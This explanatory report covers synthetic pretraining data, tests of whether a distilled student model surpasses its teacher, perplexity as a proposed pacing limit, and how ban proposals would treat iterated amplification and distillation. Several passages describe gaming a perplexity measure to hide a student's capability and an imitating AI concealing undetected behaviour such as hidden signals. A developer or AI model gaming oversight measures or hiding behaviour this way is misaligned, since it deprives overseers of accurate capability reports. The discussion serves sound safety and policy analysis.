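The most extensive test comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens each. They compared ordinary web pages with rephrased pages and with "textbooks" that a model wrote from a few keywords or an outline. To predict the results of larger runs, they fitted the formula

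L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where L is the loss on unfamiliar text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, so a lower E means that a mixture of data has a better long-run limit.

At larger training budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. The mixture also had a lower estimated irreducible loss, which is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web pages, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. For small models, the best share of textbooks in the mixture was often below 5%.

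The comparison favours rephrasing because the web pages were unfiltered. Rewriting a badly written page removes some of the clutter that a filter would, so filtering alone may give part of the speed-up.

The same caution applies to the speed-ups in *BeyondWeb*. With 40% synthetic text in its training data, a model with 8 billion weights needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the score an identical model reached after 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web pages, a 7.7-fold speed-up. But DatologyAI had selected good pages to rephrase, so the result combines selection with rewriting. The speed-up was 2.7-fold over NVIDIA's synthetic data, which also came from selected pages. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting large speed-ups.

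Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rephrasing web pages in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They mixed equal parts of rewritten pages and well-rated web pages, then trained student models, most with 1.2 billion weights. In this mixture, pages rewritten as mathematics problems gave an average score of 15.3 over 12 tests, compared with 13.8 for DCLM, the best web dataset tested. Pages rewritten as tutorials gave 14.3 in the mixture but only 12.3 on their own.

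| Study | Largest student | Share of machine-written text | Effect of a larger writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Best at about 30% | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 40% in the main tests | Little gain beyond 3 billion |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion | Best at 60–80% | Little or no gain beyond 1 billion |
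| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | Best at 12.5% for a 3-billion student, 25% for a 6-billion one | – |

The last row comes from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which used training sets of about a trillion tokens. For the larger student, the best share, 25%, was also the highest tested, so the optimum could be higher.

The best shares differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up mostly of questions, and rewriting pages as questions gives a student model practice in that format. In their experiments, turning pages into tables with a question attached raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a common-sense test from 9.3 to 7.7.

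All of these students are far smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, and the studies found conflicting effects of size. Kang and colleagues found that larger students tolerated less synthetic text, whereas in *Continually self-improving AI* the best share of synthetic text rose with the size of the student. It is therefore not safe to assume that a speed-up of 5 or 7.7 times would hold for a frontier model.

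### Why a small writer is enough

The finding about writers is more consistent. A writer needs some minimum ability, but beyond that a better model did not produce better training text. A student model with 6.2 billion weights scored 14.4 when Niklaus and colleagues trained it on text from a writer with 0.27 billion weights, 16.9 when the writer had 1 billion and 16.7 when it had 27 billion. Using a writer with 4 billion weights did help when a more complicated prompt asked it to plan before rewriting.

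This makes sense if the facts come from the page and the model rewriting it mainly changes their form, since variety would then matter more than skill. Niklaus and colleagues had two models with 1.7 billion weights turn pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions in every case examined, while SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's problems still learned more. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

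Small models also need less compute to generate pretraining data. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours. An earlier project used about 352,000 GPU hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a model that has 70 billion weights.

DatologyAI tested how much a model that writes training data contributes from its own knowledge. Student models trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web pages scored 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with short summaries by an 8-billion-parameter model raised the score to 46.7%, and replacing it with textbooks and stories that a larger model wrote largely from its own knowledge raised it to 47.1%. Condensing pages the developer already had therefore provided most of the benefit of the larger model's writing.

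In another test, a Llama model continued existing passages in the same style, and its text was as useful as 10 billion tokens of new web pages. This result is harder to interpret because, as DatologyAI acknowledges, Llama had trained on far more text than the student, so its continuations may have included facts from its training data. The result could be a form of distillation, even though Llama was prompted only to continue the passages.

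### Selecting without writing

A filter changes how often a student model trains on each kind of page, even though it adds no text. Suppose one page in 100 contains a worked proof. A filter that keeps every proof and a tenth of the other pages raises the share of proofs to about 9%. If the pages are equally long and the training budget stays the same, the student trains on human-written proofs about nine times as often.

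Niklaus and colleagues trained two identical students on the same number of tokens from web pages rated by the FineWeb-Edu filter. The student trained on pages rated 4 or 5 scored 11.8, while the one trained on pages rated 0 or 1 scored 8.8. That 3-point difference is twice the gain from mixing in mathematics problems instead of using DCLM. It exaggerates the benefit of ordinary filtering because it compares the highest-rated pages with the lowest-rated, but it shows that selecting data can affect a student as much as writing it does.

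Rewriting can also turn pages that a filter would reject into useful training data. When the researchers replaced half of the well-rated pages with rewritten versions of the badly rated ones, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

A model that filters pretraining data is a teacher in the broad sense, because its judgements shape the student's weights. It works much like the judges used in AI feedback, except that it chooses between pages written by people instead of answers written by the student. Searching the training set for machine-written text would not reveal its influence.

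### Why the practice is hard to classify

A new model nearly always surpasses the earlier models that wrote its data, but developers usually change several other things too. Qwen3's training set had twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5's and covered three times as many languages. If Qwen3 is better at mathematics than the Qwen2.5 models that wrote some of its training problems, the cause could be those problems, the additional human text or the new training methods.

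Training the same model with and without the machine-made data would separate these causes. NVIDIA did this on a small scale for Nemotron 3 Ultra, using partly trained versions of a smaller model. Adding questions that a Qwen3 model wrote from Wikipedia articles raised a factual knowledge score from 40.2% to 50.2%. Adding legal datasets, many of which another Qwen3 model wrote or sorted, raised a legal score from 64.6% to 74.7%. A third set, modelled on the training questions of public benchmarks, raised the score on difficult science questions from 30.8% to 41.9%, though some of that gain may come from familiarity with the style of question.

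These comparisons show that the data helped, but not that the student became better than Qwen3 or that Qwen3 was the source of what the student learned. The facts in the first set came from Wikipedia, and Qwen3 turned them into questions.

Rephrasing therefore falls between two clearer cases. A model that cleans up a scanned page is close to being a tool for handling human text, while one that writes a mathematics textbook from memory is passing on what it learned in training, much as DeepSeek-R1 did when it wrote solutions for smaller models to learn from. A single pretraining set can contain cleaned-up, rephrased and newly written text, sometimes from several companies' models.

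### What a ban would stop

A ban on machine-written pretraining text would rule out rephrased text, machine translations and synthetic textbooks. Developers could still train on human text, but they would run out of good pages sooner and have to repeat them. In DatologyAI's small test, training on 10 billion tokens twice instead of 20 billion different tokens once lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The loss would probably be greater for languages and subjects with little human text to repeat.

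Developers would also have to deal with machine-written text already on the web, such as the answers from OpenAI's models in the pages that DeepSeek used. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* suggests using older copies of the web, which would avoid much of this text. Developers would then lose everything people have written since those copies were made.

Forbidding machine-filtered data as well would be far more disruptive. It would rule out vision models for reading PDFs, along with most quality and safety filters, so more harmful text could end up in training. People could not take over the work, because reading 30 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 750,000 people a full working year.

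People could rate a sample of pages to train a classifier, but the classifier would itself be a model. If the ban covered it, developers would have only hand-written rules, such as discarding pages that repeat the same line many times. Exempting it would allow a filter trained on people's ratings but forbid one trained on Llama's ratings, even if both kept almost the same pages.

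## How would one tell that a student has surpassed its teacher?

Whether a student has surpassed its teacher depends on which skills count, what help the teacher may use and how much of the student's lead could be luck. Reasonable people can judge these points differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same two models. Human ratings of the answers don't settle the matter, because raters can mistake a copied style for ability. Measures that reduce a model to a single number hide many of the differences between a teacher and its student.

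### What "better" means

Take an invented teacher and student with the following scores, in per cent. The student costs a fifth as much to run.

| Skill | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 84 |
| Programming | 60 | 72 |
| Factual questions | 50 | 34 |
| Following instructions | 80 | 76 |
| Finding security flaws | 40 | 38 |

The verdict changes with the meaning of "surpassed".

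| Meaning | Teacher | Student | Surpassed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on every skill | Ahead on 3 | Ahead on 2 | No |
| Higher average, equal weights | 60.0 | 60.8 | Yes |
| Higher average, factual questions counted twice | 58.3 | 56.3 | No |
| Higher score on its own worst skill | 40 | 34 | No |
| Better at the most dangerous skill, finding security flaws | 40 | 38 | No |
| Better at that skill for the same cost | 40 | 91 | Yes |

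In the last row, the student makes five attempts for the price of one by the teacher. If it has a 38% chance of finding any given flaw on each attempt, it finds the flaw at least once with probability 1 − 0.62⁵, or 91%. This works only if a program can confirm which attempt succeeded. Real gains would be smaller because a model fails at some tasks every time. Extra attempts would help much less with factual questions, where the student has no easy way to identify the right answer.

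The strictest standard requires the student to be better at every skill, and distilled students seldom meet it. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o at science and mathematics but was far worse at recalling facts. Wang and colleagues report a student that beat a teacher of its own size on all five mathematics tests, averaging 57.8% against the teacher's 55.2%, but these tests all measure much the same skill.

Whether a student beats its teacher can depend on how the test scores are averaged, even within one subject. Fang and colleagues gave each of their six mathematics tests equal weight, and by that average their 8-billion-parameter student led its teacher by 2.3 points. But one test, MATH500, contains 500 of the 660 problems, and if every problem counts equally, the teacher leads by 89.8% to 89.0%. Weighting the tests equally is defensible, because MATH500 is easy for both models and would otherwise outweigh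 the harder contests, but the scores alone don't determine which average is right.

### Which teacher is the baseline?

A teacher's score also depends on how much it is allowed to do. If a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem on one attempt and its student has a 65% chance, the student has surpassed a teacher that answers once.

Now let the teacher answer five times and submit its most common answer. It is certain to be right if at least three answers are right, which happens with probability

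10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

The student scores 65% with a single attempt and now loses narrowly. If the teacher also has a tool that recognises a correct answer, such as a program that runs tests, only one of the teacher's five attempts needs to succeed. Its score rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and the student loses by 34 points.

The student would regain its lead if it had the same help, since a vote among five of its own answers would score at least 76%. Comparing the two models under equal conditions is fairer for a developer choosing which one to use. But for judging whether training produced something new, the teacher with tools and time is the better baseline, because the developer could get those answers before the student existed.

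The choice matters just as much for real models. The student in *Dr. OPD* narrowly beat its teacher on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, but the test was run with thinking mode off, which kept the teacher far below its best. Even under the same conditions, a version of that teacher trained further with reinforcement learning scored 54.0%, more than twice the student's score.

A student with several teachers, such as Nemotron 3.5 Super, could surpass the average of its teachers without matching the best teacher in any subject. When a model trains on its own checked answers, the natural baseline is the model before the first round, but comparing it with the model from the previous round would show whether it is still improving.

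### Chance, leaked questions and easy tests

A test contains only some of the problems that its authors could have chosen, and a different selection would give a different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that scores p on n problems, with one attempt at each, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 75% on a 30-problem contest has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/30), or about 8 points. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, all of that error comes from the choice of problems, and rerunning the model on the same problems would not reduce it. The choice of problems contributes less error when the model solves many of them only some of the time. Even so, a two-point lead is less than one problem.

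Researchers usually want a lead to be at least twice its standard error before they rule out chance. If two models with scores near 75% took separate tests, a two-point lead would need about 3,750 problems in each test to meet that standard. Giving both models the same problems reduces the number needed, because a hard problem lowers both scores. Suppose the student alone solves 6% of the problems, the teacher alone solves 4%, and they agree on the rest. The standard error of the lead is then √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²)/n), where n is the number of problems, and about 1,000 problems are enough.

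By this standard, the 2.3-point lead in the experiment by Fang and colleagues is uncertain. Four contests of 30 problems each make up two-thirds of the average, so the standard error of the student's score could be as high as 2.8 points. Sixteen attempts at each problem reduced the luck in individual answers, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. The 0.9-point lead in *Dr. OPD* is even less certain because it comes entirely from two 30-problem exams. On the other three mathematics tests, the teacher was ahead by an average of 1.8 points.

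Choosing the best result adds to the problem. The *Dr. OPD* student's score is the best of five checkpoints, while the teacher had only one score. If all five checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data, can also make a student seem better than its teacher when it isn't. A student that has memorised 10% of the answers and can solve 60% of the remaining problems will score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64%. It will appear to have surpassed a teacher that scores 62%, though its real ability has not changed. A teacher can also pass on contamination by writing solutions to test problems that it saw in its own training.

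Recent tests partly guard against contamination. The student trained by Fang and colleagues beat its teacher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, but on the 2026 exam it scored 67.5% to the teacher's 72.3%. Contamination could produce that pattern, but so could chance, since each exam has only 30 problems.

A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates the models. On MATH500, the same teacher scored 95.7%, so no student could lead it by more than 4.3 points, however much better it was. Harder tests leave more room for a lead, but they tend to have fewer problems and therefore larger margins of error.

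### Copied style

Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT show how badly people's ratings can mislead. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on shared ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

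Tests with known answers told a different story. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on a set of factual questions.

| Training | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Training on its general conversations had made the students worse at recalling facts and no better than the base models at programming or general knowledge. The students trained on about 6,000 targeted examples did much better, so imitation could teach a narrow skill but not ChatGPT's broad ability.

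The students had learned mostly style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the original 13-billion-weight model did so 13% of the time, and its most heavily trained student 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT included a list 83% of the time. The proportion of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student explained a method of reinforcement learning with the same confident opening, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT, but every substantive claim was wrong.

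GPT-4 was little better as a judge. Its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more than they did. This matters for AI feedback, because a student that has learned its judge's favourite style can appear to be catching up with its teacher. The crowdworkers may also have missed factual errors, which take time and knowledge to spot. The researchers left out programming requests because crowdworkers couldn't judge the answers reliably.

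The broader conclusion, that imitation cannot close the gap with a stronger model, has held up less well. Gudibande and colleagues used small models and fairly casual conversations. Two years later, DeepSeek's students learned mainly from checked solutions and made large gains on tests with known answers. Relying on ratings is still risky. The 70% figure from 2023 counted ties as "equal or better", so it did not show that the students usually beat their teacher.

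### Capability indices and time horizons

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any single one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 tests to compare about 200 models, including models that had not taken the same tests. Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. In a simple version, the expected score is

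1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. But if the two models are 5 and 6 units above the difficulty, they score 99.3% and 99.8%. The same difference in capability now barely affects the scores, and only a harder test can reveal it. A combined index can place all the models on one scale by using the hard test for strong models and the easy one for weak models.

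The drawback of a single capability number is that it cannot show when a student has improved at one skill and got worse at another. The student in the invented example lost 16 points on factual questions and gained 14 in mathematics, and an index could easily rate it equal to its teacher. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number is an oversimplification and that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests.

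Index scores also have error ranges, which can be wide. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year, so this range equals about five months of progress. A student that scores two points above its teacher could well be no better.

The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI used four measures to examine whether AI progress had sped up, and one showed no acceleration. That measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of tasks in which a model has only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. A student with similar training might surpass its teacher on one index but not on another.

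METR, the evaluator, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, discusses Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model works, and the figure comes mainly from software tasks.

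Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a teacher and student both have a four-hour horizon, but b is 1 for the teacher and 0.5 for the student, the teacher succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, while the student reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. The student is much worse for work where failures have serious consequences, but it succeeds more often than its teacher on tasks longer than four hours.

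### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which needs no answer key or rater. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. It is e raised to the power of the model's average penalty per token. If a model gives every actual next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

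In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods for improving AI draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He proposes using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

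OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training, and published the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average penalty, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The measure can therefore reveal changes in pretraining that a saturated test would hide.

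Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's own figures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on pretraining loss would leave out everything that reinforcement learning adds. The table's figures for OpenAI's models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of Kaplan's reply.

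| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly better pretraining loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the capability index. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

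This gap matters for distillation because much of it happens after pretraining. DeepSeek's students, for example, had finished pretraining before they learned from their teacher, so base-model perplexity would reflect none of their gains, even if a student had surpassed the teacher.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of the omission from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores rose by about 6.9 index points a year. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress did not depend on better perplexity. Ivanov cautions that closed models may differ. Developers might also put more effort into post-training if a limit kept them from improving perplexity further.

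*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out another problem with comparisons between companies, which is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a teacher and student give the same passage the same total penalty, 100, but the teacher divides the passage into 50 tokens and the student into 40. Their average penalties per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities 7.4 and 12.2, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead would solve this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. But OpenAI and Anthropic also measured loss on different private code, so outsiders can compare only the trends.

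Kaplan also warns that developers can change the figure through how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

A developer who wanted to hide that a student had surpassed its teacher could also use a less obvious trick, which might work nearly as well. Suppose tabs make up 1% of the tokens in a sample of code, and the student normally gives them a probability of one half where they occur. If the developer trains it to indent with spaces, so that the probability of a tab falls to one in a billion, the average penalty rises by about 0.2. That is more than OpenAI's recent yearly progress, but the student would still write equally good programs.

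Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that a limit on perplexity would be useful as one of several measures, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. Pachocki also acknowledges in his own post that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. One of these can change without the others. For example, a cheaper student can speed up research without being more capable than its teacher.

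## Would a ban catch iterated amplification and distillation?

Several of the proposed bans would catch iterated amplification and distillation, and the Beijing red line would allow it only while people keep taking part. In this method, copies of each model help train a better one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it as a safety method for building systems that are more capable than people but still reflect human judgement.

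### Two rounds on one question

Developers can train a model to play Go because the rules determine who won, and to recognise photographs because people can label them. Neither approach works for a question that people cannot judge well, such as which of two bus networks a city should build. The city could build one and study the results, but they would come years too late. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei propose letting a person consult several copies of the current model.

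Suppose the starting model can answer only small factual questions, such as how many people live near a given bus stop. The first round starts with *amplification*. To work out how many people one bus network would serve, a person asks copies of the model about each stop, adds up the answers and corrects for people who live near two stops. In the next step, *distillation*, the developers collect many such answers, including some about costs and risks, and train a new model to give them directly.

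In the second round, the person works on the whole question. Copies of the new model estimate how many people each network would serve, what it would cost and what might go wrong. The person decides how much extra service is worth the extra cost, and the developers train a third model to reproduce such decisions. If the person asks ten questions in each round, one answer from the third model stands in for 100 small ones. After six rounds, one answer would stand in for a million.

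In symbols, each round is

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)),

where H is the person and Aₙ is the model after n rounds. AlphaZero has the same structure, with a search program in place of the person. But the rules of chess tell AlphaZero which games it won, whereas nothing outside this loop defines a good answer. The standard lies in how the person splits questions and weighs the parts.

### The safety claim

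*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, starts from a trade-off. A model that closely imitates people is relatively safe but not much more capable than they are. A model trained to achieve results may far surpass them, but its reward will probably leave out something people care about.

The proposed solution is an argument by induction. The first model imitates a person we trust. If each copy of the model behaves as that person would, the person and the copies working together should be trustworthy and more capable than the person alone. A model that faithfully imitates this group should then be trustworthy too, and the same reasoning applies to every later round.

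This requires both steps to preserve good intentions every time. It also requires that some people, given enough time and assistants, could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. The second assumption is very strong, though a weaker version would be enough for a system only somewhat better than people.

### Can people split real questions?

The 2018 experiments tested the training loop on five artificial problems. In one, the model is given the way a single shuffle moves 64 items and must compute where an item ends up after repeating that shuffle as many as 63 times. For 32 shuffles, the combined system uses the model to find the item's position after 16, then uses it again to find where 16 more shuffles move the item from there. The model learns short sequences first and uses them to learn longer ones.

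On all five problems, amplification worked almost as well as training on correct answers. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, but it needed far less expert help. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. A second model learned to imitate those demonstrations and did the rest of the splitting.

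However, a hand-written program stood in for the person. The results are good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside score, but Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world questions. In OpenAI's account of the work, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from people.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested part of that assumption with people rather than machine learning. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

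With the best settings, chosen after the results were known, this procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Its overall accuracy was 69% with those settings and 55% to 59% with other reasonable ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some errors came from lost context. For example, one review called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were in high school. The evidence against this was spread across the review and hard to fit into a short quotation.

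A test with a modern model had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split up questions it was unsure about and give people the parts it found hardest. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on factual search questions, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very difficult academic questions, but it did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the task, which was to decide whether an AI was being deceptive.

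Each of those gains was measured on about 30 questions or fewer, so the exact sizes mean little. The model also did the splitting, which the person does in Christiano's design. The failure is still worrying because detecting deception is one of the tasks for which a safety method would be most useful.

### Objections and Christiano's replies

Errors may compound. In the shuffling problem, an answer about 32 shuffles depends on 32 answers about one shuffle. If each is right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 72% of the time. Christiano, who raised this problem, suggested having several copies discuss each decision and vote. If three copies made independent mistakes, a majority vote at each step would raise the final accuracy from 72% to about 99%. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, as Song and colleagues found, and voting does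 not correct those.

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised a broader objection. He doubted that every task can be split into smaller ones. He imagined workers who each live for one day, start with only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how any number of them could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Christiano replied point by point, and called this a disagreement about facts that experiments on simpler tasks could settle.

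In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter thought they plausibly could, but doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week. Ten minutes might be too short to learn what the others had discovered, so the scientists would carry out steps of a calculation that none of them understood. How well the method works may therefore depend on how much time and context each person gets.

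Yudkowsky objected that if good people each operate one small part of a machine and nobody understands the whole, their good intentions do not control what it does. Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. His plan was to start with weak models that are not pursuing harmful aims, combine them in a way that does not introduce such aims, and repeat. When another commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressures that produce bad aims, he answered that removing them was the goal. The safety argument therefore depends on a step that nobody in the exchange claimed to have solved.

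Yudkowsky's other main criticism concerned imitation. He found it exciting that an exact copy of a good person would be good. But exact imitation is harder than superior performance, just as it is harder to play Go indistinguishably from a historical master than to beat him. An imitation that merely passes for human could hide anything that people cannot detect. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube as requested while also sending hidden phone signals.

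Christiano accepted that perfect imitation is implausible. He instead wanted a stronger overseer to examine how the weaker model reasons, and separate methods for finding the situations where a model would behave worst. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

The owl experiment supports the worry about imitation. If each new model in Christiano's loop starts from the previous one, a flaw in an early model could pass through every round without appearing in any answer a person reads.

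### What the bans would do to it

*Iterated Amplification*, by Pace and Bird Concept, describes the method as "recursively using each new AI to build a slightly smarter and still aligned AI". The Khanna bill doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and this description could serve as the definition if the words "still aligned" were removed. The method also fits the narrower definition that some researchers prefer, because each round's gain makes the next one possible.

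ControlAI's condition would also cover the method, even though a person directs the copies. The original design, however, includes the human approval and assistance that the Beijing red line requires. The red line becomes harder to apply once a model imitates the person's way of splitting questions, as in the 2018 experiments. Christiano and colleagues also expected that very capable models might eventually choose the smaller questions themselves.

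The MIRI draft would allow small experiments, but it would probably restrict research on improving amplification for frontier models, because amplification generates training data. The Sanders and Casar bill would allow early rounds with weak models, then prohibit the method at about the point where it achieved its purpose of exceeding human abilities.

Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 paper, now proposes a delay that would apply only to much stronger models. Each round of amplification is supposed to bring only a modest gain, so ten rounds could add up to a large improvement without any model being enough stronger than the last to trigger the delay.

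A test of whether the new model surpasses its teacher would give opposite results depending on who counts as the teacher. Suppose the old model answers 60% of questions correctly, a person working with copies of it answers 80%, and the new model answers 75%. The new model surpasses the old one by 15 points but falls 5 points short of the person working with copies. The new model has to surpass the old one in most rounds, or progress stalls, so a test that treats the old model as the teacher would forbid the improvement the method is meant to produce.

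But the new model learned from the combined system and scores 5 points below it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, too, the student always scored below the system it was imitating. If the combined system is the teacher, the test would never catch the method. It would also miss AlphaZero as long as the network playing alone stayed weaker than the search that trained it.

### Possible exemptions

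Christiano thought his approach would almost certainly fail if it were even ten times slower than rival methods, because less careful developers would get ahead. This is a practical argument for an exemption, since a ban that stopped those developers but allowed amplification would make a slow, careful method more viable. However, it would be difficult to write an exemption that those developers could not use too.

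The simplest option is to require human participation in every round. Christiano's original design meets this requirement, but if approval counted as participation, so would the customer-service model in *CARE* and any other training that a company paid someone to approve without checking.

Requiring people to do some of the work is stricter, but their work can become a formality too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge questions relevant to overseeing AI. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% when a model split the questions into parts and suggested answers to them. But on the questions the model got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one of the eight sets of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

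The comparison is a serious warning for this exemption, though it does not prove that the assistance caused the fall. The person is there to catch the model's mistakes, and these people caught fewer of them while their overall accuracy improved. An inspector who checked only that a person took part, or that overall accuracy had risen, would miss the problem. A better exemption would require developers to insert known errors and measure how many of them reviewers catch, though it would still admit any other training loop whose human reviewers passed the test.

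If lawmakers instead exempted methods by purpose, a company that wanted only new capabilities could run iterated amplification and describe it as safety research. Christiano and colleagues say their work aims to let AI systems perform new tasks and to specify complex goals more accurately. The first is a capability goal and the second is a safety goal, and the same training run serves both.

An exemption for loops that only make existing abilities more reliable would not cover Christiano's method if it worked as intended, because the method is supposed to take a model beyond what the original could do. The exemption might cover other self-training loops. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained models on their own checked solutions to text-transformation puzzles. Scores rose over the rounds, but in every run the original model overtook the trained one when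 both had enough attempts. *ReSAIL* (2026) likewise reports that repeated self-distillation does not guarantee continued improvement.

The remaining option is to exempt any training in which a model learns to imitate a slower and better process built from copies of itself. This exemption would be very broad, because the slower process does not have to include a person. A model that reasons at length before answering is a slower and better version of itself, so developers who train it to give the resulting answer immediately are amplifying and distilling it.

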